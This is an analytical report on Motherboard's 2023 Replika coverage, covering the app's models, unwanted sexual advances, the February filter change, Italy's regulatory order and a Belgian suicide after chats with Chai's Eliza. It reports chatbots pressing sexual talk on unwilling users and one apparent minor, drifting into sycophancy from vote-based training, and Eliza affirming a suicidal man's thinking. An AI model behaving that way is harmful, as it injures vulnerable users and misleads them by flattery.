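# Motherboard's 2023 reporting on Replika and harm to users of companion chatbots

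## How Replika worked and who was reporting on it

Replika is a companion chatbot, a program that offers its user ongoing friendship, emotional support or romance rather than help with tasks. Luka, Inc., a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017. In January 2023 Motherboard, Vice's technology section, reported that Replika was making sexual advances to users who did not want them. In early February Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. At about the same time, Luka introduced filters that made the chatbots refuse or deflect sexual conversation, without warning users. Some users had come to depend on their chatbots for emotional stability, and Motherboard also reported on their grief.

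Some users objected to sexual messages they had not asked for, while others objected when they lost ones they valued. Knowing how the software produced its replies and what Luka was selling helps in judging either complaint.

### Origins and pricing

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, is a former journalist who grew up in Moscow. She said she began experimenting with chatbots in 2012, in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in two sittings in February 2023. One early prototype was a simple assistant for a bank. When her team tested it in small Russian towns, a woman who worked in a glass factory cried and told them that no one talked to her that way. Kuyda concluded that even very crude software could stir strong feelings, and that the feelings mattered more than the technology.

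Replika grew out of a chatbot that Kuyda made as a memorial to her best friend, Roman Mazurenko. According to The Hill, a hit-and-run driver killed him in 2015, and she trained the chatbot on tens of thousands of their text messages so that it wrote as he had. The Hill identifies the software as GPT-1, which cannot be right, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-1 until 2018. Work on Replika began in 2016.

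By January 2023 the app had two tiers, described in Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023). A free account kept user and chatbot as "friends". A Pro subscription at $69.99 a year unlocked romantic settings (girlfriend, boyfriend, partner or spouse) and erotic roleplay, or ERP, in which user and chatbot write sexual scenes together. Subscribers could also ask for "spicy selfies", pictures of a body in lingerie. The Apple App Store's strict rules on nudity limited how explicit the pictures could be. They matched the skin colour of the user's avatar but never showed a face, and one user worked out that they came from a stock of illustrations sorted by skin colour and pose.

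In practice, the tiers were never as distinct as they were on the price list. Fortune (2022) had reported the previous March that some users found their companions overly flirtatious.

### How the software produced a reply

At launch, much of Replika's conversation was scripted. For the rest, Luka relied mainly on retrieval models, which search a store of prewritten lines (Kuyda gave 100,000 as an example) and pick the one that best fits the user's last message. Luka also used sequence-to-sequence networks, the generative technology of the day, to write new sentences, but they did it so badly that Kuyda compared them to a randomiser. She put the early mix at about 90% scripts and retrieval and 10% generation, and said that by February 2023 the proportions had reversed. The shift had begun by 2018, when she estimated in Makery's *Emobots* that half of all conversation was unscripted and expected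 90% by the end of that year.

Staff can read a script before any user sees it, but not a sentence that a model writes on the spot. Kuyda gave this as a reason the product had become harder to control.

Replika next turned to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI rented out over the internet, and joined the beta test in 2020. The engineer Denis Fedorenko explained how it worked in his 2021 slides, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"). GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so the engineers wrote each chat up as a playscript. The script opened with a sentence announcing a dialogue between two persons, gave the exchange so far under the labels Person A and Person B, and ended with a label that had no text after it. The text GPT-3 wrote after that label was the reply.

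Fedorenko judged GPT-3's replies excellent, but Luka had to pay for them, could not experiment on the model directly and had to obey OpenAI's terms of use. So the team built a replacement by further training GPT-2, OpenAI's older and freely available model, on dialogues from Twitter. They compared versions by how well each predicted the target replies and what share of its replies users upvoted. Then they trained directly for upvotes, using Luka's record of past GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Fedorenko reported that the new model surpassed GPT-3 in quality, which largely meant the share of replies users upvoted.

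In 2023, the press often described Replika's software imprecisely. Vice repeated a statement on Replika's website that the app ran on the company's "own GPT-3 model", and PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* wrongly described the app as based on ChatGPT. Fedorenko's slides are a better guide to the in-house model, at least as it stood in 2021.

In that system, the model generated ten candidate replies to each request. Fedorenko's team capped the length of the input and output text after finding that 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough. Luka later told the Italian regulator that the model based each reply on the latest messages in the conversation, which is consistent with such a cap. If the cap was still in place in early 2023, a user's request to stop would soon have dropped out of the model's input, unless another part of the app had stored it.

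*Creating a safe Replika experience*, an undated post on Replika's blog that is evidently from early 2023, describes a layer of classifiers around the model. They labelled every message, whether from the user or the model, as safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. Luka used the labels during training to filter out bad candidate replies. In live conversation, the label and the relationship setting helped determine the kind of reply, so a romantic message could get a different response from a "friend" than from a "spouse". For self-harm, Luka used a curated set of responses instead of generating replies. Staff could also write scripts at short notice when a subject became controversial.

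Users also shaped the model indirectly. They could give any reply a thumbs up or down, or mark it as "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive". At intervals the app also asked whether the conversation made them feel happy, neutral or sad. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that closed the Italian investigation, gives the fullest account of how Luka used this feedback. It summarises a letter dated 8 May 2023, in which Luka told the regulator that it developed its model from the reactions, the session ratings and "snippets", small pieces of conversation that gave them context. Luka said that it removed names and other identifiers from the snippets and shuffled them.

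According to that account, a user who told the chatbot to stop but pressed no button contributed little or nothing to its training. Votes went into a shared model, so one person's approval could change what another person received.

Luka acknowledged some side effects of training on users' votes. The blog post says that votes can teach the model to agree too readily with users, and Kuyda blamed the shortness of Replika's replies on too much training on user feedback, because people tended to upvote "shorter, sweeter messages". It seems plausible that votes also made the chatbot more sexual, since subscribers who enjoyed flirtation had good reason to upvote it, but Luka has published no data that would show whether they did. Nathan Labenz, one of the podcast's hosts, asked Kuyda whether erotic use by some people changed the chatbot's behaviour for others through the training data. She replied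 that one app could not serve too many different purposes, but did not address the training data.

In February 2023, Luka was changing Replika's models in the same weeks that it added the filters. Kuyda said on The Cognitive Revolution that all users would move to a 6-billion-parameter model and then to a 20-billion-parameter one, that Pro subscribers would get a 175-billion-parameter model, and that a test offering GPT-3 as an option had already begun among new users. Users who felt that their companion's character had changed that month may have been noticing the filters, a new model, or both.

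### How many people used it

Published figures for Replika's size differ by a factor of five, and nearly all of them come from the company. Fedorenko put the app at more than 10 million registered users and more than 10 million messages a day in 2021. In January 2023, Vice reported 10 million downloads on Android alone. Two months later, Anna Tong's Reuters article *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* gave the company's count as 2 million total users, of whom 250,000 paid. By July, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023), the company was claiming 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers.

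The 10 million and the 2 million can both be right if the first counts everyone who ever signed up and the second counts people still using the app, though "total" would then be a poor word for the second figure. The subscriber figures are harder to reconcile. Either the number of paying users doubled in four months, just after a revolt among the most committed of them, or the company counted differently the second time. An eighth or a quarter of users were paying, depending on which figure is right.

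Kuyda said that about 40% of users wanted a romantic partner, though in the second session of the same podcast she said "half or 30%". She also said that users who wrote to their Replikas on a given day sent 100 messages each on average, a number she was not proud of. She said the median was lower because some users sent thousands. After 50 messages, the app showed the chatbot as tired and stopped awarding points, but the user could keep talking.

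The online communities were far smaller than any of these totals. Vice counted almost 58,000 members in the Replika subreddit, 36,000 in the main Facebook group and 6,000 in a Facebook group for people in romantic relationships with their chatbots. Even if every member of the subreddit used the app, they would make up about 3% of 2 million users. Much of the evidence about harm comes from these forums, whose members may well have been more attached to their chatbots than most users.

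### The advertisements of 2022

In 2022 Luka began advertising Replika's sexual side on Instagram and TikTok. PC Gamer noticed the campaign late in the year and quoted slogans including "NSFW pics" (not safe for work) and "hot roleplay". Several of the ads used internet meme formats, including Wojak cartoons, the crudely drawn faces popular on the forum 4chan. According to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023), Motherboard's article on the aftermath of the filters, the ads portrayed users as lonely people who could find sexual fulfilment by paying.

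The company gave conflicting accounts of the campaign. On 3 February 2023, a Reddit account in Kuyda's name posted that the ads had stopped running and that "the test was unfortunate". A publicist told PC Gamer that the company had run a single ad, focused on romance, for less than two weeks. In the magazine's view, this understated both the number of ads and their reach. On the podcast, Kuyda denied that Luka had ever promoted the app as sexual. In March she told Tong that Luka had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures alongside an experiment with "hot selfies", but said she did not consider the pictures sexual because the figures were not fully naked.

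That last statement confirms most of what was denied on the podcast. It is still unclear how long the campaign ran and how much it mattered to the business. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual content after seeing that it could raise subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that. Rodichev had spent seven years at Replika and was in a position to know, but by then he ran another chatbot company. Whatever Luka intended, people who subscribed after seeing those ads had good reason to think ERP was part of what they had bought.

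### Motherboard and Samantha Cole

Motherboard was Vice's science and technology section. Samantha Cole, a senior editor there, wrote the January 2023 article and continued to follow Replika through February, when she interviewed Kuyda.

Motherboard's owner, Vice Media, filed for bankruptcy in May 2023 (Pollard, 2023), and the investment firm Fortress bought it. Motherboard's top two editors, Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg, left after the sale. Three weeks later, according to The Daily Beast, they launched 404 Media with Cole and the reporter Joseph Cox. TheWrap described the new publication as owned by its journalists. In February 2024, Vice announced that it would stop publishing on its website, TVNewsCheck reported.

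The two main Replika articles are preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm involving AI. In a May 2024 article for 404 Media, *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, Cole criticised a Stanford study of Replika for overlooking what users had told her the year before.

### Timeline, January to March 2023

- 12 January: Motherboard's report on unwanted sexual advances is in circulation by this date, when the blog We Hunted the Mammoth (2023) cites it.
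- 1 February: Luka later uses this date as a cut-off, allowing sexual chat only for people already active on it ("legacy users").
- 2 February: The Garante's president issues an urgent order against Luka.
- 3 February: The Garante announces the order; Kuyda's Reddit account states that the sexual ads have ended.
- Early February: Users find that their chatbots now refuse or deflect sexual conversation (the February 2023 change).
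- 14 February: Know Your Meme's *Replika AI Shuts Down Erotic Role Play, Community Shares Suicide Prevention Resources* (2023) documents the reaction.
- Mid-February: Motherboard reports on users in distress.
- 17 February: Motherboard publishes its interview with Kuyda.
- 3 March: Luka informs the Garante that it has blocked access to Replika from Italy.
- 18 March: Reuters publishes Tong's article on users who lost their companions.
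- Late March: Kuyda confirms that legacy users can return to the earlier version.
- 31 March: Luka asks the Garante to lift the order.

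## What Motherboard's interviews, review reading and tests found

For the January article, Samantha Cole read reviews in Apple's App Store, interviewed users and tried Replika herself for about a month. Luka did not answer her requests for comment. Later coverage mostly repeated the accusation of harassment and left out her finding that most of the regular users she interviewed valued the app.

### One-star reviews

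Vice reported that most App Store reviews were positive, but dozens of people had given the app one star because it flirted too aggressively or sent sexual messages they wished they could turn off. "My ai sexually harassed me :(", one wrote. Another said the chatbot had claimed to have pictures of them. A reviewer who claimed to be a minor said it had asked them a sexual question and told them it wanted to touch them. According to Cole, users had complained of unwanted advances for almost two years, but many of the reviews that mentioned sexual aggression dated from that January.

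These people wrote their reviews before any journalist had questioned them, so Cole's questions can't have shaped what they said. But the reviews don't show how common the problem was, because Cole gave neither the exact number of complaints nor the total number of reviews, and unhappy users may be more likely to post. The complaints may have clustered in January because Luka had changed the software, because the sexual advertisements had brought in more new users, or because reviewers were reading one another's complaints. The January article mentions reviews only in Apple's store, but in February Vice attributed the dozens of reviews to both Apple's and Google's stores.

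Cole could not check the age of the reviewer who claimed to be a minor. Luka could not either, because its app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, according to the Garante. Replika had millions of users and no age check, so some of them were very probably children. But a single anonymous review is weak evidence of what the chatbot wrote to any child.

### Interviews with users

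Cole quoted five users, and only two of them described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot.

L.C. Kent, who downloaded Replika in 2021, said the chatbot insisted it could see he was naked, that it was attracted to him and that it was angry he had a boyfriend. Kent told it he was uncomfortable, thinking this would teach it to stop, but it seemed to push further, and he deleted the app. He had not known that a direct command could end such exchanges. His assumption was reasonable, because the company told users that Replika learned from their responses. But if the model learned mainly from votes, as Luka later told the Garante, his typed objections would have taught it little.

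The other was a Reddit user whom Cole called S, a survivor of rape and other sexual assaults. S downloaded Replika after seeing an advertisement for a companion she could talk to without fear of judgement, and she said it helped with her depression. One day the chatbot told her it had dreamed of raping her, and it began to act violently. Members of the Replika subreddit supported her. She created a second, nonsexual Replika on a free account while she tried to train the first one to be kinder. She said this worked, and that she later chose to try a sexual roleplay with the first one, which she described as gentler than anything she had known in real life.

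S described both serious distress and real comfort from the same chatbot. It is hard to say whether her efforts to train it changed its behavior, since the violent replies might have stopped anyway.

Most of the regular users Cole spoke to said Replika helped their mental health, and some used it to cope with social anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress. Wil Onishi, who had used it for two years, said it eased his depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and panic attacks. His wife supported his use of it, and he said the conversations had taught him to value her more. Even Kent had liked venting to it on bad days and making dark jokes that might have led a person to call the police to check on him.

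Onishi objected to Luka's marketing. He found the "spicy selfies" sexist and badly made, and thought the company was taking a risk by making sex a main feature. An anonymous user, who said his attachment was like a reader's feeling for a character in a novel, said the advertisements made it seem as if "someone you care about is being exploited". Another had bought the Pro subscription purely for sexual roleplay, but wanted Luka to spend money on the app's performance and memory rather than on pictures that seemed "hastily put together".

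Kent and S did not ask Luka to remove sexual content either. Kent wanted the company to label it clearly, let people opt in and provide better ways to report problems. S said it should be available to those who wanted it but "shouldn't be a default thing". But the new filters in February also applied to people who wanted sexual roleplay.

Cole did not say how many people she interviewed or how she found them. If she recruited mainly through the forums, her sample would lean towards committed users, which might explain both their warmth and how strongly they felt about the ads. She also published no chat logs from Kent or S, so readers cannot see what came just before the replies that upset the two users.

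In its February article, Vice referred to a man it had interviewed whose Replika tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop. This account is harder to trace than the others because the archived January article contains no such interview.

### Cole's month with the app

Cole began on the free tier, which set the relationship to "friend" by default. The chatbot flirted with her aggressively and proposed romantic roleplay several times, once with a sexual innuendo about a hug. She then subscribed and set the relationship to "girlfriend", after which it sent sexual pictures unprompted. When she asked for more, the results were erratic. The chatbot said it would send a picture "in a few minutes", sent nothing for hours and produced a cartoon toad the next day. A male version of her Replika would not send sexual pictures at all.

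The free-tier result is the most useful part of the test because Cole directly observed that the "friend" setting did not stop sexual advances on at least one account. However, she did not publish the full conversation or say what she had written before the chatbot's proposals. The paid-tier result is weaker evidence of harassment because she had chosen a romantic partner and then asked for pictures.

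Cole also asked the chatbot about the controversy. It first said it loved the picture feature and did not understand why anyone would be uncomfortable. When she suggested that people might not want to see Replikas as overly sexual, it replied that she was probably right. Because the model tends to agree with users, these answers are not evidence of how or why the company designed the feature.

### How other outlets retold the January article

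The accusation soon appeared in many places, mostly in retellings of Cole's article. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 456* lists seven reports of sexual harassment by Replika. One is Cole's article and five are retellings of it: Jezebel, Los Angeles Magazine's *AI Chatbot ‘Replika’ Morphed from Supportive Pal to Possessive Perv* (2023), Giant Freakin Robot's *AI Program Replika Accused Of Sexual Harassment* (2023), the Mirror's *My AI is sexually harassing me* (2023) and an item by Futurism. None of the five quotes a new interview with a user. Several changed details, as did Know Your Meme's summary of Cole's article a month later.

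| Outlet | What Cole reported | How the outlet retold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jezebel | Subreddit users complained that the "spicy selfies" were generic | Users complained of receiving them, in a passage about the free tier |
| Los Angeles Magazine | S gave her account to Cole | S gave her account on a Reddit forum |
| Giant Freakin Robot | One reviewer, who claimed to be a minor, described two sexual remarks | The chatbot made one remark to "some users" and allegedly made the other to "a minor" |
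| The Mirror | Dozens of one-star reviews complained of advances | "A dozen" did |
| Know Your Meme | Most regular users she interviewed used the app for their mental health | The majority of Replika users were not there for sexual content |

Giant Freakin Robot also called the free tier's advances "clearly an attempt" to sell subscriptions. Some of Cole's interviewees suspected that Luka was motivated by money, but she had no evidence that anyone had designed the advances to sell subscriptions.

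Futurism added a little reporting of its own. Its writer appears to have looked at the newest reviews and found several from the previous week that objected to the roleplay, including some from users of the free version.

The seventh report in the database is independent of Cole. *My Replika Keeps Hitting on Me* (2021) is a personal essay on Medium by a woman who had set her relationship to "friend". Her chatbot, Ada, still made sexual overtures, declared its love and proposed roleplay. She wondered whether she had set it off by describing her sourdough starter as "sticky and musty". The essay supports Cole's statement that complaints went back almost two years, as do the user reports in Taylor's *I downloaded an infamously creepy A.I. bot app*, a Fortune article from March 2022. Luka's sexual advertisements of 2022 came out after the essay, so they can't have been the original cause of the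 advances, though they may have made the problem worse.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects and automatically summarises news about AI. The OECD's *Replika AI Companion App Accused of Unsolicited Sexual Advances and Harassment* (2023) states that the app harassed "users, including minors and sexual assault survivors" and caused direct harm. The page labels that text as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views. If the monitor drew on Cole's article or its retellings, the plural "minors" goes back to one anonymous review. Counting database entries as separate confirmations will overstate the evidence.

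### Refusals and grief in February and March

By mid-February users were reporting the opposite problem. Their chatbots changed the subject when users flirted, or answered sexual roleplay with "let's change the subject". Some seemed not to remember who their users were. An administrator of a Facebook group wrote that erotic roleplay was "dead" and said the news came from Luka, which had not commented publicly.

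Motherboard tested its own Replika on two successive days and reported inconsistent results. On Tuesday the chatbot mostly deflected requests for sex or told the reporter to say what they wanted. On Wednesday it was more responsive and suggested a "make-out session". Luka may have adjusted the filters in between, or an unchanged filter could have blocked one conversation and let through the other, because the model generated several candidate replies to each message. Two sessions are too few to tell which, but they show that the block was not yet complete. According to users and Motherboard's test, the sexual pictures had stopped.

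The article's best-known quotations express grief. "It's like losing a best friend," one user wrote. Another described crying after a last loving conversation and wrote that it was "hurting like hell". Both quotations appear to come from forum replies, and Motherboard gave no names or details of the writers' circumstances. Moderators of the Replika subreddit posted a list of support resources, including links to suicide hotlines. Futurism also reported the list, along with a popular post asking journalists to take the community's distress seriously.

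The moderators evidently thought some members might be at risk. Vice did not report any suicides or attempts, or estimate how many users were distressed. When it said people were "in crisis", it was describing their posts, not reporting a clinical assessment.

Anger at Luka's silence was as prominent as grief. In an open letter, one user complained that Luka had left everyone "speculating in the dark". Another, who had also spoken to Motherboard for the January article, said again that Replika offered much more than sex, but could not believe that Luka would market sex so heavily and then reverse course without warning. A third advised patience, guessing that the company was quiet because of the Italian investigation. Some subscribers said they had obtained refunds.

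Reuters separately interviewed users and named them. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, told Tong that he had turned to Replika when the pandemic temporarily closed his business. Over three years, his friendship with a chatbot called Lily Rose became a romance, and they "married" in the app. Early in February, the chatbot began rebuffing him. He called Lily Rose "a shell of her former self", though he sometimes glimpsed her old personality before the chatbot turned cold again. Isolation troubled him most, because he did not know how to tell people around him that he was grieving. On the forums he met a woman mourning her own chatbot, and the two began to support each other and roleplay by text.

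Andrew McCarroll had started using Replika, with his wife's blessing, while she was having mental and physical health problems. He said it felt as though the company had "lobotomized" his chatbot. "The person I knew is gone," he told Tong. His remark clearly expresses identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual after a software change. The users who told Motherboard that their chatbots had forgotten them may have felt something similar.

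These interviews are stronger evidence than unsigned posts because readers know who is speaking and something about how each relationship developed. Tong asked Butterworth's wife for comment, but she declined. Butterworth supplied a screenshot of Lily Rose, which appears in Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). Kuyda confirmed to Tong that Replika no longer allowed adult content, so the refusals are not in doubt. But Tong was looking for people the change had hurt, and two accounts aren't enough to estimate what share of users felt the same way.

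Washington Post reporter Pranshu Verma also spoke to several users, according to Post Reports, the newspaper's podcast. One was T.J. Arriaga, a 40-year-old musician in California who had lost many family members around the time he downloaded the app. He fell in love with his chatbot, Phaedra. When he tried to start a sexual conversation after the change, it asked to talk about something else, according to Inquirer Technology's *Man Falls In Love With Phaedra AI And Gets Rejected* (2023). Three newsrooms gathered similar accounts from users, so it is very unlikely that one reporter or one forum invented the grief.

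The incident databases add less evidence. The AI Incident Database lists the February change as Incident 474, with Motherboard's article as its only report. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries on it, *Replika AI Chatbot's Removal of Sexual Features Causes Emotional Harm to Users* (2023) and *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features*. The phrase "mental health impacts" in the second entry again comes from an automatic summary of news coverage. Users' own accounts of distress are evidence of harm, but none of these reporters compared people's mental health before and after the change.

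### A death after conversations on Chai

At the end of March 2023, Motherboard covered a more serious allegation about a different app, Chai. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), by Chloe Xiang, was about a Belgian man who had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the app. Xiang took the facts of his death from La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), which gave the man and his widow the names Pierre and Claire. The Belgian newspaper had interviewed Claire and her parents for about two hours and read the conversations saved on Pierre's devices.

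The logs make this case better documented than Kent's or S's. La Libre found that Eliza went along with Pierre's reasoning almost every time, never contradicted him and seemed to deepen his worries. It told him that his wife and children were dead and that he loved it more than Claire. When he spoke of suicide, it did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

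Claire was convinced that the man would still be alive if not for the chatbot, and a psychiatrist he had seen from time to time agreed. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, said the case showed an extremely strong emotional dependence (reliance on a chatbot for emotional stability) that had led to the man's death.

According to the same reporting, Pierre's distress had begun about two years earlier, when he grew obsessed with climate change and cut himself off from his family. Claire had sent him to an emergency department well before he discovered Eliza, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. He may therefore have been at risk before he used the chatbot.

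None of this clears the chatbot, since constant agreement may harm vulnerable people most. The logs show what Eliza wrote and that it failed to discourage him, and they make it plausible that the conversations contributed to his death. They cannot show what he would have done without those conversations. Neither newsroom cited an inquest or medical records, and La Libre gave no clinical reasoning for the psychiatrist's opinion.

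Xiang's own reporting was about the app. Chai's co-founder William Beauchamp told her that after learning of the death, the company had added a message offering help to users who discussed suicide. Motherboard tested the app and found that it could still produce dangerous material about suicide. The test is good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate at the time, but it has little bearing on what caused a death some weeks earlier. The other co-founder, Thomas Rianlan, said that Chai itself had optimised the underlying open-source model to be "more emotional, fun and engaging". Xiang also quoted the linguist Emily M. Bender on the risks of using language models in sensitive situations, but Bender had been commenting on Koko, a different service.

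Details also changed as this story spread. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* (2023) described Pierre as severely depressed, a diagnosis that La Libre had not reported. Xiang's article restated Motherboard's work on Replika more firmly than Cole had. It presented the unwanted messages as fact rather than as users' reports, and said some users had "experienced mental health crises" after the filters arrived.

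Families have since sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, over similar allegations. In January 2026 the company settled several lawsuits by families whose children had died by suicide or been harmed in other ways after using its app, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). Courts had treated the chatbot as a product rather than as protected speech, which makes it easier to hold a company responsible for a harmful design. The settlements did not establish whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

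## What the regulator's and the company's records show about the removal

The Garante's documents support the claim that Italy acted in February 2023 in response to journalists' reports about Replika, though they do not show that Motherboard's article was the decisive one. The evidence that Luka removed ERP because of Italy's action is much weaker. Luka denied it, and the order did not require the removal.

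### The order of 2 February

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for the full board. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), took effect as soon as Luka received it.

The Garante's firmest findings concern children. It found that Replika did not check new users' ages or block people who said outright that they were minors, and that the chatbot went on giving those people plainly unsuitable replies. The Garante published no transcripts and did not say how many conversations it had examined, but its findings are still much better evidence of a risk to children than the one anonymous review in Motherboard's January article.

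Luka's age rules for Replika contradicted each other. Both main app stores rated Replika for people over 17. The terms of service banned children under 13 and allowed older minors to use the app with a parent's permission, while the privacy policy mentioned only children under 13.

The order also covered emotionally vulnerable adults, but on weaker grounds. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and manage stress, and the Garante reasoned from this description that features acting on a person's mood could increase the risks to fragile users. It did not identify anyone who had been harmed.

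The Garante based its case on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires a company to have a lawful basis for each use of personal data and to tell people how it uses their data. It found that Luka's privacy policy explained almost nothing about how the company used data, especially children's, in breach of Article 13. Luka also could not rely on a contract with minors as a lawful basis, because Italian law does not let them make contracts of this kind. The Garante also cited Articles 5 and 6 (the general principles and lawful bases), 8 (children's consent), 9 (sensitive data, including data about sex life) and 25 (building data protection into a product's design).

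Luka had to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately and report within 20 days on what it had done. DeepLearning.AI's *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* gives 23 February as the deadline for stopping, but that seems to be the deadline for the report.

In its order, the Garante did not tell Luka to remove erotic roleplay, in Italy or elsewhere. It objected to sexual content because children and fragile people could receive it, and it did not discuss roleplay with willing adults.

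### Which press reports prompted it

In its 2025 decision, the Garante wrote that news reports, alongside its own preliminary checks, had led it to open the investigation. By the regulator's account, then, journalism helped bring about the 2023 order, but it is harder to establish which reports did. The order refers to recent, detailed press reports of tests on Replika, and the Garante did not name an outlet in either document.

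Motherboard's January article does not fit the Garante's description of the press tests very well, although it is an obvious candidate because it had appeared about three weeks earlier and drew on app-store reviews complaining of sexual content, as the Garante did. According to the Garante, the tests showed that Replika had no filters for children and gave them unsuitable replies. Samantha Cole did not pose as a child, and her only evidence about minors was the anonymous review. She also cited reviews only from Apple's store, while the Garante cited both main stores.

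At least one other report therefore probably contributed to the order. An Italian newspaper or website would be a likely source for a regulator in Rome, but that is a guess. Motherboard may have started the coverage that reached the Garante, contributed to it, or played no part in it.

In March, Motherboard described reviews by people who said the app had tried to start sexual roleplay even after they told it they were underage. This closely matches the Garante's finding, but the article came out seven weeks after the order, so it cannot have been one of the reports the Garante had read.

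### Luka's explanation of the filters

After users began complaining, Kuyda acknowledged the new filters and cited ethics and safety, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. Some users said on the Reddit forum that the filters also interrupted affectionate, non-erotic conversation.

In May 2023, Luka told the Garante about filters that looked for keywords, phrases and patterns associated with self-harm, insults or murder, and could make the model change the subject. If the filters for sexual content worked the same way, they would easily have caught tender messages that used the same words as sexual ones.

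Kuyda gave Motherboard her fullest early explanation of the removal in an interview on 17 February. She said that Replika had been intended as a friend from the start and was never meant to be erotic. The change, she said, was that generative models now produced 80 to 90 percent of the conversation. Some people had begun romantic relationships with their Replikas, and she described the chatbots as "even taking these conversations further".

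This last remark partly supports the users who complained in January. Kuyda accepted that the software could escalate a conversation by itself. But she was talking about people who had already started something romantic, so she did not concede that Replika made advances to unwilling users.

She gave more detail on The Cognitive Revolution that month. She said Luka had first reacted to erotic use, in about 2018, by disallowing it, but relented after hearing from users who were disabled, bereaved or otherwise unable to have a relationship. By 2023, she said, Luka could not make the app fully safe while people had access to unfiltered models, and she feared that the most vocal users would pull the whole product towards sex. The company would now keep the app "PG-13", allowing romance but not explicit scenes.

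Kuyda called the change a "conscious decision" and said it had cost the company a little revenue. Luka gave users no notice, although Kuyda had expected them to be angry. She expected this because users had reacted almost as strongly when Luka once removed the option to choose a profile picture for their Replika.

When Nathan Labenz suggested that nobody was pressuring the company, she agreed: "No one pressured us at all". This is hard to take literally, because the Garante had ordered Luka earlier that month to stop processing Italian users' data. She may have meant only that nobody had demanded the removal of ERP, and the Garante had not. She also acknowledged that growing scrutiny of AI had played some part. In March she told Tong that neither the Italian ban nor investors had anything to do with the decision.

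When journalists said Luka had been selling sex, she pointed to everything else it had built. A team of 100 had worked on memory, a 3D shop, home decoration and exercises designed with clinical psychologists. She said Luka could have made tens of millions of dollars a month if it had wanted an adult product.

Even if all of that is true, it does not answer the charge, because a company can build a memory feature and still sell erotic chat. Rodichev, the former head of AI, had told Tong that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model. Kuyda replied that Luka had "never promised any adult content" and that customers had found their own way to unfiltered conversations. Luka's price list and its 2022 advertisements suggest otherwise. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* also supports Rodichev's account, describing how people used Replika for sex almost immediately and the company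 rolled out features accordingly. Kuyda told the magazine that advertisements with female avatars attracted more subscribers than those with male ones.

Kuyda and Rodichev may largely have been describing different periods. Nothing contradicts Kuyda's claim that Replika began as a friend, and users probably discovered erotic chat before Luka planned for it. But by 2022 Luka was making money from erotic chat, and on that point Rodichev's account fits the evidence better.

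### Did the Italian order cause the removal?

The timing is the main reason to think the Garante's order caused the removal. The Garante announced the order on 3 February, and users were reporting refusals within days. But neither Luka nor anyone else has published the exact date the filters went live. If Luka switched them on before it received the order, the order could not have been the cause.

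The scope of the order is evidence against the view that Luka removed erotic roleplay (ERP) to comply with it. The order applied only to users in Italy, and Luka complied by blocking both the app and the website there. Removing ERP for users in other countries did nothing to satisfy the Garante. Luka might still have worried that other European regulators would follow, because the GDPR applies across the EU, but the company has not said so in any letter or statement.

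On Friday 24 March, Kuyda announced on Reddit that anyone with an account from before 1 February could go back to the old version of the app, including erotic roleplay. Days earlier, Tong had reported her saying that Replika no longer allowed adult content. The Italian order would remain in force for another three months. Luka evidently did not think the order prevented erotic chat in other countries.

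On the podcast, she had called the upset users a small minority, but according to Motherboard, she wrote in the announcement that users commonly said their Replika's personality had gone, and that for many "this abrupt change was incredibly hurtful". She also said that Luka would develop a separate app for romance, with advice from psychologists and relationship experts.

Access to the old version was a concession to people who had already formed attachments, and the stricter limits stayed in place for everyone who joined later.

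One week after that post, Luka wrote to the Garante asking it to lift the order. Luka said it had, among other steps, limited sexual conversation to users active on 1 February and closed it to new users. The Garante's summary of the letter lists this step, along with the age checks and the new privacy policy, among the measures Luka described with specific reference to the order.

Two weeks after Kuyda said the clean-up had nothing to do with Italy, her company was offering the surviving part of it to the Italian regulator as a reason to let Replika back in. This casts some doubt on her statement but does not prove that she misled Tong. A company trying to get an order lifted has reason to mention any step that might help, including those it took for other reasons, and the Garante may have been the one that grouped the steps together.

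The cut-off date, 1 February, was the day before Stanzione signed the order. Luka may have already begun to restrict sexual chat by then, or it may have chosen the date later because it came before the trouble started.

Concern about attracting investors is another possible explanation for the removal. Tong reported that many leading venture capital firms avoid businesses linked to pornography, and that Character.ai, a rival chatbot company, had raised more than $200 million soon after removing pornographic content. Character.ai said it had never supported such content. Two of Replika's board members, both from venture capital firms, did not respond to her questions. Her reporting shows that Luka had a commercial reason to remove sexual content, but not that any investor asked it to.

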